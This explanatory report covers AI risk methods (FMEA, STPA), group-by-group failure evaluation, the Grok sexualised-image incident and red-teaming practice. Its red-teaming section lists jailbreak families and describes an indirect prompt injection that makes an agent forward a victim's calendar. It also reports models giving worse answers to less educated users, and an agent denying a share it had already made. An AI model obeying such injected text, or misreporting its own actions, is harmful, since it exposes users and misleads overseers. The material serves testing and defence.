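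*To Agree or To Be Right?* (2026) adapts the three FMEA factors to models that interpret medical images. It combines them with a geometric mean so that a very bad result on any one factor lowers the whole score. Its "severity" factor measures how readily a model abandons a confident answer when challenged, rather than what happens to the patient. A geometric mean ranks failures in the same order as a plain product, so it would not separate the two failures that score 144.

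All of these calculations depend on scores that may be guesses. One researcher whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed objected that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". If the pharmacy doesn't know how often its assistant will get methotrexate wrong, the occurrence score could be anything from 1 to 9 and the product anything from 72 to 648. Ranking by severity first reduces this problem, since people can usually judge how bad an overdose would be before they know how often it will happen. Asking a language model to fill in the scores doesn't help much. According to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of such tools, language models can suggest new failures and speed up the writing, but they score inconsistently and need human checking.

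### System-theoretic process analysis

Like other component-by-component checks, FMEA can miss accidents in which every part works. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded during descent. The computer received a touchdown signal and disabled the thrusters while the craft was still in the air, and it crashed. The *STPA Primer* calls this kind of event a component interaction accident.

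STPA is designed to find such accidents. It grew out of work by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argued in the early 2000s that safety depends on how people, machines and organisations control one another. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the procedure, which begins by identifying the outcomes to avoid.

A *loss* is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the dose assistant, the losses might be a patient's injury or death, a patient going without a necessary drug, and a leak of someone's health information. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. One hazard is that a patient is following a dosage that is unsafe for them. Analysts restate each hazard as a safety requirement, such as that the system must not leave a patient following an unsafe dosage.

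The next step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who directs whom and what information they get back. The doctor sets the patient's dose and sees the results of blood tests. The pharmacy's managers choose the leaflets and filter settings, and receive complaints. The assistant shows the patient a dose and receives whatever the patient types. Each controller acts on a *process model*, a picture of the situation that may be wrong. In software, this can be an assumption the designers built in.

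Analysts then take each instruction in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA provides four prompts, shown here for the instruction "tell the patient the dose":

- **The controller does not give it.** The patient guesses.
- **The controller gives it, and that is unsafe.** The assistant states the standard dose to somebody whose doctor has prescribed less.
- **It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order.** The assistant gives the dose first and asks about allergies afterwards.
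- **It lasts too long or stops too soon.** This hardly applies to a single answer, but it would if the assistant also sent reminders and carried on after the doctor had stopped the drug.

Finally, they write *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe instruction might occur and how it would lead to harm. In a scenario for the second prompt, a doctor halves a man's dose of digoxin, a heart drug, after a test shows that his kidneys no longer clear it properly. The man still has his old tablets at home and isn't sure how many to take, so he asks the assistant for the usual dose. The assistant identifies the drug, finds the right leaflet and correctly quotes the usual adult dose, and the filter confirms that the answer matches. The man goes back to the dose his doctor had just stopped, and the drug builds up to a dangerous level.

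No component broke, but the assistant's designers had assumed that the standard dose applied, and the assistant had no way to receive the doctor's change. Its answer would pass a test of factual accuracy. A careful FMEA team might still have found the problem, but only if someone had listed tracking prescription changes as one of the assistant's functions.

A better model or filter would not solve this. The assistant could ask whether a doctor has recently changed the dose, or the pharmacy could connect the assistant to its prescription records. Connecting the records would make a leak of health information more likely, so the analysts would have to repeat the analysis, starting from the list of losses.

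STPA doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is, so it can produce a long list with no obvious place to start. Analysts can, however, trace each scenario back to a loss and begin with those that lead to the worst losses. Mylius defends using a qualitative method because data about severe AI risks are scarce, but accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

### Trials of these methods on AI

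Researchers have tried both methods on AI systems, mostly in small demonstrations. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied FMEA and STPA to programs that turn text into pictures. They ran workshops with 15 professional artists from six countries and interviewed eight people who built, evaluated or managed such programs. They then analysed three stages: filtering the training data, combining the image model with other models, and use by artists. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

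For the data-filtering stage, FMEA identified 22 failure modes, 12 of them with clear social or ethical implications. In one, a filter meant to remove foreign words also removed new English words used by particular social groups, so the program might not understand artists from those groups. STPA found this problem too, and also found that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the engineers to build the filters. FMEA missed this cause because it covered only the steps of filtering.

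These results show that the methods can generate plausible failures without access to the model's internals, but not how many of those failures would happen, because the researchers did not track a product in use. None of the researchers had ten or more years of experience in safety engineering, and they describe their analyses as illustrations rather than complete maps.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses and, again, image generation. They found that the control structure can change with the rules around a system. The sepsis system is supposed to advise doctors, but if a hospital requires them to use it, the software starts to constrain their decisions. Some losses were also hard to anticipate because retraining, an update or a new use of the AI could make the safeguards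 out of date without breaking anything.

The range of possible uses for image generators was too wide to analyse, so the researchers limited their analysis to the production and publication of a particular picture. A team mapping a general-purpose chatbot would have to do something similar for each important use, and could easily miss a case like that of a man looking for a substitute for salt.

Mylius tried STPA on a published safety argument for an AI agent that works inside a company. He found technical, human and organisational causes of failure that the argument, which was not meant to be exhaustive, had not made explicit. He worked from a paper rather than a company's actual system, and recommends a trial with information from developers. He argues that this need not be expensive, citing a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of its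 services. They found defects, and according to Google, doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

Language models could do some of this work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used one to draft loss scenarios and another to group them, but warns that this can skew which scenarios people consider and that the results are candidates rather than a complete list. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) ran an automated STPA tool on itself. The tool listed the hazard that it might carry details from one system's analysis into another's, which could leave the pharmacy with a table of another product's hazards.

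Neither FMEA nor STPA can settle whether a product should exist. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. Analysts could make it slightly safer, but that would not answer the objection that a machine shouldn't classify people this way.

### Whether affected people change the map

The people who map failures can only draw on what they know. In the interviews at six companies, a research scientist called "who is in the room" one of the biggest challenges in assessing risk, and an AI ethicist worried that the team was imposing an American view on the rest of the world. A product manager said that bringing in outsiders takes time because the company must first find them and teach them about the product. For the dose assistant, a patient with a drawer full of old tablets is probably more likely than the engineer who wrote the filter to think of the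 digoxin case.

The text-to-image study by Rismani and colleagues gives some evidence of what participation adds. Developers and artists both cared about efficiency, diversity and reputation. The artists also spoke about creativity and access to artistic tools, and both became losses in the STPA. But each of the three hazards in the data-filtering analysis also threatened something the developers had named, so the analysis might have found the same hazards without the artists.

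The choice of participants also limited what the workshops could reveal. Every artist had already used text-to-image models professionally, so nobody represented artists who refuse to use them. The paper mentions artists' concerns about their livelihoods and about companies training models on their work, but lost income is not among the six losses it lists. In the later sepsis study, the researchers met a developer and relied mainly on a published paper. The four losses they listed covered the babies' lives, the doctors' time and reputation, and patient privacy, but none concerned the parents.

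Inviting affected people is still sensible, particularly when they know how they would use the product and the developers don't. It is unclear how much this improves the map, because none of these studies made the same map both with and without them. That comparison would not take very much work, since each analysis takes 10 to 12 hours, plus the workshops. Evaluators could then check both maps against later incidents, including those that neither group had foreseen.

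## Do failures fall more heavily on some people than on others?

Failures often fall more heavily on some people than on others, and an average failure rate can hide this. To check whether a product such as the pharmacy's dose assistant serves some customers worse than others, evaluators usually report results separately for different groups of people, which is called *disaggregated evaluation*. They choose the groups, collect enough test cases for each, and compare how often the system fails and how much harm the failures cause.

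Suppose the assistant gives a bad answer to 1% of all questions, and customers who write in a second language ask 5% of the questions. If the failure rate for those customers is 8%, the rate for everyone else is:

(1% − 5% × 8%) / 95% ≈ 0.63%

Out of 10,000 questions, second-language customers ask 500 and get 40 bad answers, a failure rate of 8%. Everyone else asks 9,500 and gets 60, a rate of about 0.6%. Second-language customers therefore get bad answers nearly 13 times as often, and the overall rate of 1% describes neither group well.

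An evaluator has to estimate these true rates from a sample. If 8 of 100 questions from second-language customers go wrong, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) runs from about 3.5% to 15%. Even the bottom of that range is more than five times the rate for everyone else, so the test shows that there is a gap, but the assistant could be failing these customers on anywhere from one in 28 of their questions to one in seven. A random sample would need about 2,000 questions to include 100 from this group, so it takes less work to collect extra cases from the group on purpose.

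Small samples are even worse at showing that there is no gap. If the true failure rate for second-language customers were 2%, about three times everyone else's, a test with 100 of their questions would turn up one failure or none about 40% of the time, and the evaluator might then report no difference. The evaluator would need about 500 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

The evaluator also has to consider how much harm the failures do. Two groups may both get bad answers 2% of the time, but if one group's bad answers are needless referrals to a pharmacist and the other's are overdoses, the failures harm the second group more. The same wrong dose may also do little harm to a healthy adult and a lot to someone with failing kidneys.

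### Two early studies

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. Two existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so the researchers built a new one balanced by gender and skin type. The programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Gendered Innovations, a website hosted by Stanford University, gives error rates of 12% for darker-skinned men and 7% for lighter-skinned women.

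A program's average error rate can depend heavily on the make-up of the test set. A program with exactly these four error rates would average under 7% on a set in which 86.2% of the faces were lighter-skinned, with equal numbers of men and women, but about 14% on a balanced set. Splitting the balanced results by gender alone would give 21% for women, and splitting them by skin type alone would give about 24% for darker-skinned people. Both figures are well below the 35% for darker-skinned women.

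*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The study found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

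The researchers traced the problem to the algorithm predicting the cost of care, when the health systems wanted to find the sickest patients. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them. Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes. One costs her insurer $12,000 a year and the other $7,000, because the second woman has trouble getting appointments. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first woman ahead of the second for help.

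Obermeyer and colleagues found this failure by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. Comparing the predictions with the actual bills would not have revealed it, and making the cost predictions more accurate would not fix it. A disaggregated evaluation can therefore miss a harm if it uses the same wrong measure of success as the system.

### Language models

A chatbot can get clues about a user from details such as spelling, dialect and remarks about work or family. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) tested whether information about the user changes a model's answers. The researchers gave models factual questions with short descriptions of invented users, who differed in education, English proficiency and country of origin. Every model did worse in some way for users with less education or weaker English, and worst for users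 with both disadvantages. Anthropic's Claude also withheld information from less educated users more often.

The gap between users from inside and outside the United States was much smaller among those with more formal education. The researchers also saw a large drop for users from Iran, and conjectured that a similar drop was unlikely for Western Europeans.

Companies have since replaced the models in this study, so its results are weak evidence of how large the gap is today. The study isolated the effect of the user's stated identity by giving the model a description of the user and keeping the question the same. But few people begin a question about tablets by describing their schooling, and a real user with weak English might also phrase the question less clearly. The gap in real use could be smaller than in the test because the model has less information about the user, or larger because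 it also misinterprets the question.

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers. The study suggests this as a possible cause, because it may unintentionally reward less accurate answers for less educated users. Ratings are a stand-in for the quality of an answer, much as cost was a stand-in for illness in the health algorithm.

Evaluators can study dialect, age and disability with a similar design, the matched pair, in which they ask each question twice and change only one feature. Suppose they ask a model 1,000 questions in standard English and again in a regional dialect. The model gets 900 right both times, 40 wrong both times, 45 wrong only in dialect and 15 wrong only in standard English. The gap in error rates is (45 − 15) / 1,000, or three percentage points. If dialect made no difference, the 60 questions with different results should split roughly evenly, and a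 split as uneven as 45 to 15 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. A split of 32 to 28 would give no evidence of a difference, but it would not rule out a small one, or a large one on some other kind of question.

Matched pairs work less well for people in mental distress. Distress can change over time, unlike a first language, and a user may show it only after an hour of conversation. The right answer may also depend on whether the user is distressed. A plain figure may help a nurse who asks how much of a drug is dangerous, but giving it to somebody who has just written that life is pointless may be a serious failure. Such failures have led to lawsuits over deaths. A test that rewarded identical answers would therefore score this dangerous behaviour as fair. Evaluators need to decide what a good answer looks like in each situation and measure how often the model gives it.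 Providers cannot simply compare failure rates for distressed users and everyone else in their logs, because they detect only some of the users in distress.

### People who never used the system

All these comparisons are between users, but AI systems also hurt some people who have never used them. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's million users are fraudsters, and each sends chatbot-written messages to 5,000 strangers. If one recipient in 1,000 loses money, there are 500 victims. A survey of users would miss these victims, even if the results were broken down by age, sex or language. The users' answers would be unlikely to reveal the fraud either, since only one user in 10,000 is a fraudster and the fraudsters may report that they are very satisfied with the service.

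A large case of this kind began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X started asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok had a public account on X that anyone could ask to alter a picture. Users had it put women and children in bikinis or sexual poses, and the account posted the results. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

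Because the account was public, outsiders could count the images. The research group AI Forensics published an early analysis, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, followed the account for 24 hours. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign and research group, drew a random sample, and The Decoder reported its figures in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

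| Who counted | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images, from 25 December to 1 January | 53% contained people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people presented as women |
| Oh | Images posted over 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or undressed someone |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
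| CCDH | 20,000 images, from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million in total, including about 23,000 of children |

The percentages differ partly because the groups counted different things. Conger and colleagues counted images of women, using one AI model to find women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. CCDH counted men, women and children. Its definition of "sexualised" covered sexual positions, underwear or swimwear, and fluid intended to look sexual, so it included some pictures that a stricter one would exclude.

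The estimate for children is based on 101 images in the sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture could widen it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This overstates what CCDH established, because 23,000 is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and CCDH used its own definition instead of a legal test. The finding is still serious, since even the low end of the range is thousands of sexualised images of children in 11 days.

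None of these figures is a count of victims. CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether people had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the images may show consenting adults, and others may show the same woman many times. Researchers who studied Mr. Deepfakes, a forum for fake sexual videos, did count people, and found 43,000 videos of 3,800 individuals, or about 11 each. In the Grok images, women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire, which suggests that they bore most of the harm, but calculating a rate for women would require knowing how many women appeared in all the images, including those that were not sexualized.

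Measures of user satisfaction, accuracy or engagement would have missed the people in these pictures. A man who asked Grok for a picture of a colleague in a bikini and got a convincing one had no reason to complain, though the colleague might have. A test of how well Grok followed instructions would have marked the picture as a success. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that the network had just had its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images. Evaluators can include the people depicted by counting them in a sample of the system's output, and by taking complaints from people who have no account.

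X restricted image generation on its network to some paying users on 8 January and banned pictures of real people in revealing clothing the following week. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. But Grok's own app and website could still produce much more explicit images, including full nudity. Those images were private, so a count of the public account's images could not show whether the abuse had stopped or moved there. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

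### What regulators found about Grok

Canada's privacy commissioner assessed the safeguards most thoroughly, opening an investigation in January 2026 and reporting in June. The commissioner concluded that the companies had no valid consent to use people's personal information for sexualised deepfakes and had launched the image tool without proper safeguards. According to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*, the commissioner recommended suspending the tool until xAI showed that its safeguards worked. The company refused but agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits, and the commissioner had no power to force it to do more. According to Mondaq's *A Grok And A Hard Place*, the companies disputed the findings and said they had taken all reasonable steps.

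A Dutch court reached a similar view of the safeguards in March. X and xAI told the court that they had filters to reject certain kinds of sensitive request, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. *X's Grok ordered to halt non-consensual 'nudified' images involving Dutch residents* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the judges found the safeguards ineffective and ruled against X.

Other cases are unresolved. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had made no finding of a breach by the October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), when it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. The European Commission had still not decided its case in December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

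EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok, although Grok was part of X or closely tied to it. The reports treated protecting minors mainly as verifying ages and controlling what children could access, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Age checks protect children who use X, but somebody could alter a school photograph of a child who has no account.

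### Practical obstacles

Most products don't record whether a user has a disability or left school early. Evaluators can ask volunteers, recruit a panel, describe invented users to the model, or guess a user's group from what they write. Guessing is easy but tends to make gaps look smaller. For example, the pharmacy's second-language customers have a true failure rate of 8%. If a program identifies 80% of them but also wrongly labels 5% of everyone else as second-language, more than half of the customers it labels will be native speakers, because native speakers are a much larger group. The measured failure rate for the labelled group will be 4%, half the true rate for second-language customers.

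Asking people directly gives better data but raises privacy concerns. A file that links health questions to disability and nationality would do serious harm if it leaked, and a published failure rate for a group of only three people may reveal who they are. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) points out that an evaluation can itself harm people, including those whose data it uses. The pharmacy could reduce this risk by testing with paid volunteers and keeping their details separate from its customer records.

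Groups also overlap, and both *Gender Shades* and the 2024 study of chatbots found the worst results for people with two disadvantages at once. But six languages, five age bands, three levels of education and a yes-or-no question about disability already produce 180 combinations. At 500 cases each, the pharmacy would need 90,000 test questions. If it tested every combination for a difference at the usual 5% threshold, it should expect about nine false alarms even if the assistant worked equally well for everyone.

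The pharmacy therefore has to choose which groups to examine. It makes sense to start with groups where the harm map gives a reason to expect trouble, such as arthritis patients on a weekly drug, and groups who would be badly hurt by an error, such as small children. Evaluators can then search the results for gaps nobody predicted, as long as they treat any they find as tentative until they have checked them on new cases. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* asks evaluators to document these choices and their reasons, because the choices affect what they find. For example, a company that breaks down its results only by age could miss a gap between speakers of different languages.

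Closing a gap between groups isn't always an improvement. The pharmacy could translate its leaflets and test the assistant with second-language customers, which would lower the 8% rate of bad answers they get. It could also close the gap by letting the rate for everyone else rise to 8%, but that would make the assistant worse for those customers without helping second-language customers.

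## How do red teams test for misuse and abuse?

Red teams test for misuse by acting as the people who would commit it. They try to get a system to help with a fraud, a cyberattack or a campaign against a particular person, and report what worked so the developer can fix it. Testers may lie to the system, rephrase a refused request or spend an hour building up to a harmful one. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) distinguishes this adversarial approach from ordinary evaluations of trustworthiness and bias. Red teaming can also reveal harm to people who never use the system, but only if someone tells the testers to look for it.

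Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that can search the web and wants to know whether the chatbot would help a man harass his former partner, Clara.

### An exercise from start to finish

The team first has to define the harm, because "harassment" is too vague to test. It might count four outputs as failures: a threat addressed to Clara, a false story about her that her employer could believe, her new address, and advice on reaching her after she has blocked him. It should also say what doesn't count, such as a civil message asking for his books back.

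The team next writes a *threat model*, a statement of who might misuse the system and with what aims, skills and resources. Clara's former partner can't program, but he knows her friends and what frightens her, and he has months to keep trying. So the team can skip attacks that need a copy of the model's parameters and concentrate on ones that take persistence and personal knowledge. It would need a different test for an online mob of thousands who know only her name.

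The company then chooses testers and decides what they can use. A caseworker from a domestic violence charity will probably know tricks that an engineer wouldn't think of. The testers need the finished product, because the model alone can't search for an address. Clara should be an invented person with web pages made for the exercise, so that nobody finds a real woman's address.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. A sensible test allows as many attempts as an attacker is likely to make. If a chatbot gives in to a certain request 2% of the time, a tester who tries once will almost certainly see a refusal, but an attacker who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.98^50).

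Testers usually start with a plain request and change their approach when the system refuses. They record every conversation in full, along with the model version, the settings and any searches the chatbot made. They need the failed attempts to calculate a success rate, and the developer needs the settings to reproduce the problem. Because an attack may work in one session and fail in the next, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) suggests running the test several times to estimate its success rate.

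Someone must then judge the answers. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, distinguish whether the model complied with the request from whether its output could cause harm. Suppose the chatbot complies by inventing an address for Clara. Her former partner can't use it to find her, but he might turn up at a stranger's door, so the team could reasonably count the answer as a failure by the chatbot. The team should decide how to count such cases before it sees the results.

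Many teams use a program to judge whether an attack succeeded, and the measured success rate can depend on which program they choose. When Wan and colleagues had eight automated judges score the same 520 answers from an older Llama model, one gave an attack success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%. They recommend stating the criterion for success, reporting the judge's instructions and cut-off score, and checking its verdicts against a small sample labelled by people.

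The developer can fix a weakness by training the model to refuse, stopping the search tool from returning home addresses, or flagging an account that keeps asking about one woman. The team then retests with the old attacks and with new ones, since the model may have learned to refuse only particular wordings. The retest should also include harmless requests that look similar, because Clara may want help describing the threats to the police, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss threats couldn't help her.

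### Families of attack

Most attacks belong to a few families, which testers often combine.

| Family | How it works | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | The attacker asks the model to speak as a character without scruples | Imagination |
| False context | The attacker presents the request as fiction, research or self-defence | A plausible story |
| Escalation | The attacker starts with innocent questions and moves towards the harmful one | Patience |
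| Splitting | The attacker asks for harmless-looking pieces and puts them together elsewhere | Some planning |
| Disguise | The attacker mixes languages or alters characters so that filters miss the meaning | A little technical knowledge |
| Automated search | A program keeps changing the prompt until something works | Programming, and sometimes a copy of the model |
| Altering the model | The attacker edits the parameters to remove the tendency to refuse | A copy of the model and technical skill |
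| Indirect injection | The attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read | A way to put text in front of the agent |

The threat model determines which of these matter. Wan and colleagues tried automated search and alteration on two older Llama models that anyone can download. By their own labels, the search worked on about 5% of requests. The success rate for alteration was 58 to 91 percentage points higher, depending on the judge and the model. A red team that only types prompts into an open-weight model therefore leaves out the more effective attack. Clara's former partner uses a company's website and can't alter the model.

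Someone trying to misuse a model could easily build up to a harmful request over several messages, which many researchers don't test. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming data, and 19 of them worked only with single prompts. The paper cites research in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns of conversation in English.

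### Experts and paid crowds

Experts are the obvious choice when only a specialist can tell a dangerous answer from a useless one, as with instructions for making a poison gas. They may also know how a crime works in practice, which is why the caseworker belongs on Clara's red team. The main drawback is that a company can't easily repeat manual testing for every update. Srivastava and colleagues describe it as slow and dependent on skilled people and extensive planning. A handful of experts may also miss problems outside their field.

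Paid crowds provide more testers for less money. Researchers had already used them on smaller chatbots, but the usual reference for crowd testing is *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which describes an exercise at Anthropic. The researchers hired 324 workers in the United States and asked them to chat with an AI assistant and make it "behave badly". Each worker wrote a short plan before an attack, picked the more harmful of the assistant's two replies at every turn, and rated the attack's success from 0 to 4 at the end.

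The crowdworkers produced 38,961 attacks and reported success in about 35% of them. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, so pay for all the attacks would have totaled roughly $60,000 to $75,000, or less than $2 an attack. Reviewers sorted a sample of the attacks by topic, and bullying and harassment was among the five most common.

Ganguli and colleagues also used the results to make the assistant safer. They trained a scoring model on the workers' choices between replies and used it in two ways. In *rejection sampling*, the assistant writes 16 replies and shows only the two scored least harmful. This made it the hardest to attack, though apparently often because it gave evasive answers. They also used reinforcement learning to train the assistant itself to write replies that score well. By the scoring model's measure, larger assistants trained this way were harder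 to attack than smaller ones, but assistants without this training showed no such trend.

The crowdworkers missed many possible attacks. None of them tried to get harmful computer code, although the models had been trained on code. Anthropic's own staff found role-play attacks that were absent from the crowdworkers' data. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and a few of them filled in a template for insults, a quick way to earn money when paid by the task. None of the 115 workers who answered a survey about themselves was under 25, so the exercise may have missed forms of bullying familiar to younger people.

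Ganguli and colleagues also deliberately gave the workers no definition of harm, so the workers had to decide for themselves what counted as harmful. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the attacks, the agreement score among their ratings and the original worker's was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised the score to 0.49. People would probably agree more often if they had a written definition like the one for Clara.

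### Public events

Public events recruit almost anyone who wants to take part. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three that the non-profit Humane Intelligence helped run in late 2024. The first was part of the American government's ARIA pilot and enrolled 457 people online. Participants tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. For the second, the organisers picked testers from the 30 highest scorers to attack office software in person at a security conference. In the third, run with a Singaporean government agency, testers looked for bias across nine countries and languages.

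Events like the Singaporean one can find insults and stereotypes that a team in California wouldn't recognise, and they give small companies access to testers they might not be able to afford. The events need a platform, scenarios and a scoring system. They can't safely cover everything, since few organisers would want hundreds of strangers to practise getting a model to help with stalking.

Kennedy and colleagues argue that public red-teaming events deliver meaningful results and that most countries developing AI could hold them. They do not report how many weaknesses were found, and several of the researchers worked for the organiser. Their paper shows that such events are feasible, but not that they find more weaknesses than a company's own red team would.

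### Automated attackers

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, replaced the human tester with a language model. The attacking model writes a question, the target answers it, and a classifier scores how harmful the answer is. Reinforcement learning can then make the attacker write more questions of the kind that worked. Its reward is roughly:

reward = harm score of the answer − β × drift from the attacker's original way of writing

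The penalty for drift, set by β, discourages the attacker from settling on one strange question that scores well. Ganguli and colleagues report that the method found groups of people whom a chatbot discussed offensively, as well as leaks of private training data.

Automated attackers need little hardware. The one that Feffer and colleagues used for 22,500 attacks fits on a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory. But the prompts they generate are often repetitive, and practitioners told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that many differ by only a few words. An attacker trained this way also learns to look for whatever the classifier recognises. A message telling Clara that the blue door suits her would terrify her, because it means he has found her new house, but a classifier would probably label it a compliment.

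Microsoft's *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) supports using both people and programs. According to Srivastava and colleagues, its eight lessons include that automation increases coverage, that human oversight remains essential, and that red teaming differs from benchmarking. On Clara's red team, the caseworker could think of the blue door, and a program could then try a thousand variations on it.

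### Agents that use tools

An agent that reads email, searches the web and sends messages creates two further problems for Clara. Her former partner could tell his own agent to send her a message from a new account every hour. He could also attack her agent by sending an email with hidden instructions to forward her calendar to him. A test that treats the user as the only attacker would miss this second case, because the user is the victim.

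Testers have to judge what an agent does as well as what it says. An agent may say it won't share a calendar that it has already sent, so testers must record every tool the agent used and what changed as a result. Some developers also use software to inspect an agent's reasoning for signs that somebody has hijacked its goal.

These tests take more preparation than a chat. The team has to build a fake inbox, contacts and websites, and reset them after each attempt. If it used real ones, a successful attack could send a threat to a real person. Simulated tools avoid that risk, but they may leave out a detail that would make the attack work or fail in real life. Public testing is also possible. The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed include a competition in which at least 1,000 people attacked AI agents.

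### What testers look for depends on what they start with

Many red teams start with prompts someone else wrote. Ten of the 22 practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had reused existing data, and they usually adopted its definition of harm too. One chose mostly prompts about illegal activity, considering fake news about celebrities less severe. That priority is defensible, but a false story about a named person is one of the four things Clara's red team is looking for.

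The other twelve created their own data, which gave them more control and gave their own assumptions more influence. One team collected social stigmas from people and publications, then kept those that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. None of the 22 participants had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, and the interviewers often found that nobody had asked who would be at risk. Fifteen participants were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the findings reflect academic research more than testing inside companies.

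Instructions can also change the results, and Feffer and colleagues tested this. They took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human testers, including the set from Ganguli and colleagues. A language model rewrote each set to target one of three kinds of harm (to autonomy, to the body or to the mind) at one of three levels of detail. For harm to the body, for example, the broadest version mentioned only physical harm, the next specified loss of life, and the narrowest specified directions for making the poison ricin.

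This gave 45 sets of instructions (5 × 3 × 3). For each set, an attacking model wrote 100 prompts to use against each of five open-weight models, refining each prompt based on the target's replies. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10, with 6 or higher counting as a success. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

| Kind of harm | Success with broad instructions | With narrower ones | With one specific harm |
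|---|---|---|---|
| To autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More detailed instructions did not reliably help the attacker, possibly because models are more resistant to attacks on some specific subjects. Attacks on GLM-5.2, the largest target, succeeded 13.9% of the time under the broad instructions on physical harm and 5.3% of the time under those that mentioned ricin. But broad instructions also let the attacker succeed with something milder, so the higher rate doesn't mean that they exposed more dangerous failures.

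The style of the instructions also affected how often attacks succeeded. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was 15.1% with a definition of harm and 18.7% without one. Short and long instructions led to higher success rates (18.0% and 19.2%) than medium ones (14.9%). A stronger commercial model produced the same main patterns both as attacker and as target.

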